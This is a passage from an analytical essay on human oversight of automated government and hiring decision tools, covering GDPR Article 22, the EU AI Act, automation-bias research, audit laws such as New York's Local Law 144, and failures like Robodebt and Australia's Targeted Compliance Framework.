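Auditors usually examine a tool before an agency adopts it or after it has done harm. Many laws also require human oversight, so that somebody looks at the tool's output while the decision can still be changed. This preserves a check only if the reviewer can recognise wrong advice and act on it.

### What the main laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view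 and contest the decision.

The article does not specify who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender turned down a woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency would not have had to give the woman an explanation, and the lender could not have explained the score because it had not calculated it.

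Britain kept a version of Article 22 when it left the EU, but looser rules have applied since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires them to tell the person about the decision and to let the person comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only if the decision involved no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

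Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools used in benefits, policing, migration and hiring. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

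These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a week before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Under the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency with an older tool may therefore have almost four more years before Article 14 applies to it.

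Article 22 may change too. The European Commission proposed to weaken it from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026). The group's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states omitted this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

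### How a nominal reviewer changes which rules apply

An organisation can move a decision outside the scope of Article 22 or Article 22C by having a person approve it. The British version's safeguards include the right to obtain human intervention, but an applicant loses that right if an official was already meaningfully involved. If the official only glanced at the file and a regulator accepts this as meaningful involvement, the applicant never gets a proper human review.

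Regulators have tried to prevent this. Under European guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and the British regulator has said that rubber-stamping does not count. But rubber-stamping is hard to prove. An applicant gets a letter with an official's name on it and cannot see how long the official spent on the case. A low override rate does not prove it either, as the earlier comparison of two benefit offices showed.

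This distinction may determine whether the Dutch tax office needs a specific law to use automated tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for closer examination. In 2024 the government's lawyer thought that such selection was probably automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR, which would have required such a law. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) disagreed. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) advised that no such law is needed if a person assesses the case meaningfully before the selection has any consequences.

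The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later found that the tax office did not always have meaningful human intervention after a selection, or could not yet demonstrate it. The legality of the office's selection tools depended partly on that intervention. The authority asked the office, which had falsely accused parents in the childcare benefits scandal, for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test the tools against the legal requirements.

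### Green's case against oversight requirements

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and materials about risk scores. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful" without precisely defining the term.

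Green's first finding is that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the disputed cases in courts and child welfare, because a person already makes the final decision. Giving officials discretion does not help if they use it badly. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants. Requirements for meaningful review rely on explanations and training, but Green found little evidence that these help people spot errors.

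The second finding is that oversight requirements lend legitimacy to faulty tools. An agency can praise a tool for being more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that staff check it. Austria's employment service called its algorithm objective and precise, but also described it as only a "second opinion". After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although someone more senior had chosen to use it. The chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

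Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court allowed a risk score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. To improve sentencing, the score has to change some sentences, and then the judge's discretion does not resolve doubts about its accuracy.

The first finding is probably too sweeping. Many of the experiments Green cites tested members of the public, and a judge who rejects a recommendation may have aims other than predicting crime. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. Staff in Michigan also seem to have prevented many false fraud findings. Even so, an agency cannot assume its own reviewers will do as well.

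The second finding rests on examples and argument, since nobody has measured whether agencies buy worse tools because a person will review the output. But it doesn't depend entirely on the first finding, because even a fairly good reviewer can become an excuse for not fixing the tool and can take the blame for managers' choices. Green would therefore require agencies, before adopting a tool, to justify it publicly and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

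### Can oversight work under the right conditions?

Other researchers accept much of this criticism but think people can oversee tools if their organisations prepare them to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature that doesn't reduce harm would not count as effective oversight.

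Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. A person may take over when the system fails, catch its individual errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. They also want to divide oversight among different people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might look for a decline in accuracy across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the model. Dividing the work answers part of Green's criticism, because a single reviewer usually cannot see a pattern across cases. However, Gaube and colleagues do not test whether organisations that adopt their framework prevent more harm.

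The most ambitious of these goals is hard to reach. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat that benchmark when people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore adds most when they have knowledge or abilities that the tool lacks.

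The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, also takes a middle position. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system, and recommends treating a tool as automated when people rely on it heavily. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer can intervene, has the relevant information, is really free to override the system, and intends to reduce the risks to the people affected.

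### Five questions about a review

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers similar ground in more practical detail in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft it released for public consultation. Together with the EDPS's advice, the draft suggests a test that an auditor or a court could apply to a particular office.

| Condition | Question | Evidence to ask for |
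|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the result in either direction? | Software settings and examples of reversed decisions |
| Independent information | Can the reviewer get facts that the tool did not use? | The screen the reviewer sees and records of enquiries |
| Time | Is there enough time to examine a difficult case? | Cases per day and how long each file stays open |
| Skill | Could the reviewer decide the case without the tool? | Results on sample cases decided without it |
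| No penalty | Can the reviewer disagree without suffering for it? | Targets, appraisals and what happened after past overrides |

Reviewers can have formal authority that they cannot fully exercise in the software. Spanish police officers could raise a woman's VioGén risk rating but not lower it. In an example from the Dutch draft, a manager sees that a monitoring program has sent a warning about the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the error.

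Independent information is probably the condition that agencies most often overlook. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can repeat the calculation but has little reason to reach a different answer. In one example from the draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. A reviewer who can see the calendar or ask the worker will catch this at once. Similarly, a reviewer with outside information will see that a suspicious empty address field belongs to someone whose address is secret for their protection.

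The time spent on each case is easier to check. An official who has to approve 140 cases in a seven-hour day has an average of three minutes for each. But the average can mislead, because the official could spend ten seconds on most files and use the time saved on a few hard ones. That may be sensible, so an auditor should look at how the time varies between cases before concluding that the review is a formality.

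A skilled reviewer knows both the subject and roughly how the tool works. Few people may know both, so the Dutch authority suggests that caseworkers and technical staff sometimes review cases together. It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the tool does and comparing the answers. An agency that does this regularly would also find out whether its staff are losing the ability to work without the tool.

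Penalties for disagreeing are often informal. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to the computer's profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. Reviewers may also put their employer first without being threatened. The EDPS describes an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from a discriminatory one. The professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

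An office that does badly on any one of these five questions probably lacks meaningful review, and doing well on all five does not guarantee it. The very experienced radiologists described earlier could see the mammogram, had the skill to read it and were free to disagree, but wrong suggestions still misled them more often than not.

### What a remedy has to achieve

A remedy can help reviewers catch more wrong advice and still make decisions worse. With *e* again the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *h* and *f* the shares of wrong and right ones that reviewers override, a review of yes-or-no decisions reduces errors only if e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f, which means

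h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50, or 5 percent, are wrong. To override more wrong recommendations than right ones, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one. If the tool is wrong in 1 percent of cases, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

| Review | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Wrong final decisions |
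|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 20 (40%) | 19 (2%) | 49 |
| More sceptical | 30 (60%) | 38 (4%) | 58 |
| Better at spotting errors | 30 (60%) | 19 (2%) | 39 |

The sceptical reviewers and the discerning ones catch the same number of wrong recommendations, but only the discerning ones improve decisions overall. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If wrongly refusing a benefit does far more damage than wrongly granting one, an agency might reasonably accept more errors in total to prevent some wrongful refusals.

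### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-supported remedy is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the tool's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. People who must answer first can't save effort by accepting the advice, so this result fits the economic explanation of why attention falls.

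In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting automated advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced reliance on wrong advice the most, so an agency that chooses designs by staff satisfaction may remove the most effective ones.

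Professionals may become more stubborn if they give a provisional answer before seeing the tool's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. That looks more like the sceptical review in the example than the discerning one. With only 19 participants, the study is a reason for caution but not for abandoning the remedy. An agency could reduce the problem by sending disagreements to a second official who has seen neither answer.

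### Having to justify a decision

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability improved detection, but the participants were students, and they had to account for how well they did whether or not they had agreed with the aid.

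Requiring officials to fill in a form only when they override the tool will probably slow down overrides without improving detection, for the reasons given earlier.

### Explanations

Explanations of a model's advice have the weakest record of the popular remedies. The largest relevant test in medicine is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave written cases and chest X-rays to 457 hospital clinicians. Some clinicians saw advice from an ordinary model and others saw advice from a deliberately biased one. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

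| Advice shown | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost to biased advice, and chance could easily account for that difference. In some cases the highlighted area had nothing to do with the disease, but this did not reliably alert the clinicians. The EDPS also describes an earlier experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

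The EDPS lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption, but also recommends that systems explain their decisions. Both positions can be right, depending on the task. The EDPS cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when a task is hard and the explanation is simple. In their experiments, people worked through mazes, and an explanation that marked the route let them detect a wrong answer quickly. An official can't check a family's risk score that quickly from a statement that income contributed 0.3 to it, but might be able to if the explanation pointed to a document they could open, such as the payslip behind the income figure.

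### Planted errors

Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners immediately whether they spotted the weapon. One reason is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. A reliable tool creates a similar problem for its human reviewer, because its errors are rare.

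Planting errors makes them more common. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues suggests that people who see more targets mainly become more willing to report one, so they also raise more false alarms. In a benefits office, planting errors could lead officials to overturn more correct decisions, and the agency would have to count these as well. Feedback on individual answers may help officials distinguish wrong decisions from correct ones, as it may have helped the programmers described earlier find more hidden defects in their second round.

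According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the Dutch draft recommends planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping", and monitoring how often reviewers reject the tool's output. It also suggests mixing people whom the tool did not select into the files that reviewers receive, so that being under review is no longer evidence against anyone. Planted errors are the only remedy that measures *h* directly. However, the agency must make them resemble the tool's real mistakes and remove them before they affect a claimant. A reviewer who learns to spot an impossible birth date may still miss a plausible income figure that belongs to someone else.

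### Training

Telling people about automation bias does little to prevent it, but letting them see a tool fail helps somewhat. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who saw the errors checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not completely.

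This is stronger evidence that training makes people check more than that it helps them catch wrong advice. Extra checking takes time in every case but helps only if people recognise the error when they look at it. Training on failures is therefore most likely to help if it uses mistakes the tool has actually made, which the agency must first have found and recorded.

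## Which institutional arrangements keep checks working?

Training and planted errors can improve reviewers, but even good ones cannot decide whether the agency should have bought the tool, or find everyone who suffered from the same mistake last year. Those tasks require institutional oversight, which examines whether and how an organisation uses a tool. The best evidence for such oversight comes from field trials of audits in other areas, such as pollution control. For most other arrangements, researchers have at most measured whether organisations comply.

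### Justifying a tool before adoption

Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions, and that the public or an elected body then approve it. The agency would first have to show that the tool belongs in the decision. Legislators would ban some uses outright, as several American cities have done with police facial recognition. For other uses, whether the tool belongs depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the tool, given its test results, its openness and the stakes.

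| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether to investigate a family requires a great deal of discretion, unlike awarding a child benefit that depends only on the children's ages.

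The agency would also have to show that its staff can work with the tool. Developers would first test the tool with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to it. Green found no existing policy that required testing people and the tool together before adoption.

Green's local model for the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them. Green also argues that leaders who adopt a tool without evidence that staff can oversee it should lose the right to blame those staff when it fails.

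This last point is persuasive, but nobody has tested the whole proposal. Amsterdam's Smart Check experiment was close to the proposal's first stage, and the results led the city to abandon the tool. Approval by elected politicians protects less if the agency misleads them, as officials did with Robodebt.

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems before adopting them. A department fills in a questionnaire about a system's likely effects, and the answers determine which of four impact levels applies. The department must publish the results. A system can decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. A system at the top level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

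But the department scores itself, and it can lower its score by describing its safeguards. Suppose a system scores 55 percent of the maximum, which puts it in the third level (51 to 75 percent). If the safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the points available for them, the score drops by 15 percent, to about 47 percent. That puts the system in the second level, where a person doesn't have to make the decision.

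In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario counted about 300 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tried. At the time, the government had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools probably fell outside the directive that requires assessments, which covers only decisions about people or businesses and at first exempted older systems, so the gap doesn't show how many departments broke the rules.

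### Public registers

A public register lists an agency's tools, usually with each tool's purpose, data and supplier. It can alert a journalist or lawyer to a tool they would otherwise not know about. The British register was still very small in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that departments would have to use it.

The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and had more than 1,000 entries by late 2025, but a large register can still be incomplete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public bodies about their AI systems. They reported 433, including some experiments, and only about 5 percent were in the register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they reported.

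An auditor could check an agency's register of automated decision tools against its contracts and software invoices, which are more likely to be complete because suppliers want to be paid. Registers make other checks possible, but there is no good evidence yet that they lead to fewer wrong decisions.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law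 sets no minimum.

Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. The city keeps no central collection of reports, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The 44 reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants.

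These numbers cannot show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. The law applies to the first, which gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and two other criteria 30 percent each, but not to the second, which gives the score 30 percent and the other criteria 35 percent each. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the result, which is that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

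Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. Withholding it can cost them up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing it could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. This may partly explain why 96 percent of the impact ratios in the first published audits were above 0.8.

Missing data can make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom the tool selects 50, and 100 women, of whom it selects 45. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the auditor leaves them out. If 40 of them were men, of whom the tool selected 20, and 60 were women, of whom it selected 15, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could hide ratios below 0.8 in many of the real audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that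 the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how they get access to the tool and what evidence they collect.

The city barely enforced the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the responsible city department in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's office found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, but 75 percent of the calls that auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

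The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has since gained money and staff under a commissioner who favours tougher enforcement generally. The city has also been slow to set rules for its own tools. Smart Cities Dive reports that in August 2026 the Comptroller found the city still had no finished requirements for approving them, three years after an earlier audit recommended better controls.

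The law has produced information that did not exist before, but the published audits cannot show whether hiring has become fairer.

### Who chooses the auditor

Local Law 144 lets employers choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private firms to measure their pollution, suggests that this is a serious weakness. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows that auditors hired in the usual way tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

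An audit also has to be likely enough to worry the people being audited. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. When officials told them that an audit was certain, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points.

Both trials are strong evidence that independent audits can change what organisations do, not only what they write down. But anyone with the right equipment can measure smoke or dig up a road to inspect it. A wrong benefit decision is harder to recognise, so audits of decision tools may have smaller effects.

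### Which cases to examine

An auditor usually has time to examine only a small share of an agency's decisions. The agency in the earlier example has 10,000 cases and 100 errors, 60 of them in 200 unusual cases. If the auditor can examine 200 files and recognises every error in them, the number of errors found depends heavily on how the auditor selects the files.

| The 200 files examined | Unusual cases among them | Errors found, on average |
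|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all cases | 4 | 2 |
| 100 unusual cases and 100 random others | 100 | 30 |
| All the unusual cases | 200 | 60 |

The random sample has about a 13 percent chance of finding no error at all. An auditor who wants to correct as many decisions as possible should start with the unusual cases. But the error rate in those cases is 30 percent, so using it as an estimate would greatly overstate the overall rate of 1 percent. To estimate the overall rate from the mixed selection, the auditor has to estimate the rate separately for each group and weight it by the group's size.

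Random samples are still necessary because an auditor can target only the unusual cases that somebody has already identified. Suppose that 20 of the other 40 errors concern 50 people whose employers pay them every four weeks instead of monthly, and nobody at the agency knows that the tool mishandles their income. An audit of the 200 known unusual cases will never reach them. If a group makes up a share *q* of the remaining cases, a random sample of *n* cases misses it completely with a probability of about

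(1 − q)^n

Here *q* is 50 ÷ 9,800, or about 0.5 percent. A sample of 200 misses the whole group about 36 percent of the time, and the auditor would need almost 600 cases for a 95 percent chance of including at least one member. One sample is unlikely to reveal the problem, but a series of samples can. If the agency handles a similar 10,000 cases every month and the auditor draws 200 from the remaining 9,800 each time, a year's samples will contain about ten errors. About five will involve people paid every four weeks, a large share for such a small group. The agency can then add this group to the list of unusual cases.

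It would be sensible to spend most of the effort on known unusual cases and the rest on random samples every month. Complaints, successful appeals and overrides can also help identify which groups to target, although they miss people who stay silent.

### When the checkers share the mistake

An auditor who mistakes an error for correct practice will not catch it in any sample. This happened in Australia under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises unemployed people for missing appointments or other compulsory tasks. After repeated failures, a person loses one week's benefit, then two weeks', and then the benefit altogether, and must wait four weeks before reapplying.

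Until April 2022, the law said officials "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed this to "may" so that officials could spare, for example, someone who missed a morning appointment but came later that day. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment automatically once an official recorded that there was no excuse, without the official considering whether cancelling was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost their benefits unlawfully in this way.

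Two agencies ran the system, and both had quality checks. The checks missed the error because staff compared decisions with the agencies' own understanding of the law, and both agencies believed the amendment required no change. The policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. One agency had asked about the change from "must" to "may" before the bill reached parliament, but dropped the matter after the other reassured it. Outside lawyers working on a different question noticed the problem in September 2023.

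An auditor should therefore start from the text of the law and trace each requirement into the software, as the Ombudsman's guide recommends. At least some auditors should also come from outside the agency, since outsiders are less likely to share its assumptions. The case is good evidence of how internal checks fail, but not of how often outside auditors would do better.

### Rules for suspending a tool

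After the outside lawyers' warning, the department took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice and almost ten months to pause the cancellations. It had draft advice by March 2024 but did not act until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers. Another 45 people still lost their benefits automatically because the pause did not cover a related section of the law.

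A suspension trigger would take this choice away from the agency. The agency or its regulator would decide in advance that, for example, the tool must stop if more than 30 percent of the appeals decided in a quarter succeed. The table shows how often this rule would stop the tool if 20 percent of appeals normally succeed.

| Appeals decided in the quarter | Successes needed to stop the tool | Chance of stopping it at the normal 20% | Chance if the true rate rises to 40% |
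|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 62% |
| 50 | 16 | 3% | 90% |

When there are few appeals, the rule often stops a tool that has not changed and often misses one that has become much worse. A small agency should wait until it has enough appeals before applying the rule, or also use the error rate from random audits. Agencies could evade the rule by conceding cases before a ruling, as the Australian government did when it cut Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero, so the count should include every case where the agency drops its decision after a challenge.

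MiDAS was the automated system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. The agency lost so many appeals against its fraud findings that almost any rule for suspending a system when too many of its decisions are overturned would have stopped MiDAS, though the backlog of appeals would have delayed the suspension.

Existing rules rely more on the agency's judgement. The EU's AI Act will require an organisation to suspend a high-risk system if the organisation has reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and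 a way to appeal. An agency must stop using any high-impact tool that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Agencies published compliance plans in autumn 2025, which mostly name the responsible officials and describe procedures. Their earlier record gives reason to doubt that they will comply. A previous memorandum set a similar deadline of December 2024, and agencies obtained extensions for most of the roughly 200 tools they had listed as affecting rights or safety. M-25-21 replaced that memorandum before the extensions ran out. Counting the tools that agencies have switched off would measure the rule's effect much better than counting plans.

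A suspension also needs a rule for restarting. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the Australian cancellations stay paused until the head of the department was satisfied that it had fixed the errors, which leaves the decision with the organisation that made the errors. According to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), some of the most severe penalties were due to resume in late October 2026, after a pause of more than two years. The department cited IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how these solved the problem.

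### Reasons, proof and appeals

People can help to correct decisions about them if the agency gives reasons they can check. For example, a casual worker can disprove a letter's claim that an employer paid them $1,000 in every fortnight of May, but nobody can disprove a letter that reports only a risk score of 14.

General disclosure is much less useful. From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and organisations covered by the Privacy Act (MinterEllison, 2026) must state in their privacy policies which types of decisions they automate and what personal information they use (Pinsent Masons, 2026). A claimant can learn from this that the agency uses automation, but not why it refused the claim.

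Putting the burden of proof on the agency helps people who do not reply. Under Robodebt, the agency could raise a debt against someone because they had not replied. If the agency had carried the burden of proof, those people would have owed nothing until an official obtained evidence, though the government would also have missed some real debts. No study has compared similar schemes with and without this rule, but the history of Robodebt is a strong argument for it.

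An appeal is of little use if the appeal body cannot change the result. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes Australian assessments in which a reviewer can only order a new assessment, which the system again decides. This could correct a factual error, but if the rule itself were faulty, the system would reach the same result again.

For most of a year, staff in Australia could not override the tool that sets funding for older people's care at home, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government allowed overrides after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". An applicant whose result is wrong but plausible may still have no remedy.

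A successful appeal can correct many cases if the agency applies the ruling to everyone in the same position. The agency's lawyers must first work out whether the error lay in the facts of one person's case or in a general rule. If it lay in the rule, staff search the records for everyone affected when the tool applied that rule, and correct their cases without waiting for them to ask. In the earlier example, appeals corrected only 200 of the 4,000 wrong debts, but one ruling could have corrected them all if they all had the same cause.

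An agency may reasonably think a ruling against it is wrong. A sensible rule would give it a few weeks either to appeal or to apply the ruling generally, and would require it to stop making similar decisions in the meantime. When a tribunal ruled against income averaging, the department behind Robodebt neither appealed nor applied the ruling generally.

The American Social Security Administration has a limited version of this rule. When a federal appeals court interprets the law differently from the agency, and the agency does not seek further review, it publishes an "acquiescence ruling" and follows the court's view for claimants in the states that the court covers. People whom the agency refused between the judgment and the publication can have their cases reconsidered, but only if they ask. The agency adopted this system after a long dispute in the 1980s over its refusal to apply such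 judgments to other claimants. The system shows that even a very large agency can apply rulings beyond the original case.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the Australian agencies plan how to correct many cases at once. This suits software especially well, because the records usually show whose cases a wrong rule affected.

### Staff who refuse or report

Staff may notice an error long before an auditor arrives, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt. American federal law protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Many countries also protect employees who report wrongdoing, but often not at every step of reporting.

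Richard Boyle, an Australian tax official, complained internally in 2017 about aggressive debt collection and later spoke to journalists. Courts held that the whistleblower law did not protect how he had gathered evidence, which included secretly recording conversations and photographing taxpayers' information. He pleaded guilty to four charges in 2025, and the judge recorded no conviction. An official who suspects that a tool has made the same mistake in thousands of cases would face a similar difficulty, because proving the pattern requires other people's records. An agency could reduce the risk by letting staff pass case numbers to an ombudsman, who can obtain the files lawfully.

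Some evidence suggests that incentives affect how often insiders report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the comparison concerns rewards more than protection for whistleblowers. It still suggests that many employees know about wrongdoing but keep quiet when they have nothing to gain from reporting it.

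### Australia's unfinished reform

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in July 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations. It also proposed a separate bill that would make it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance from the Ombudsman (iTnews, *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*).

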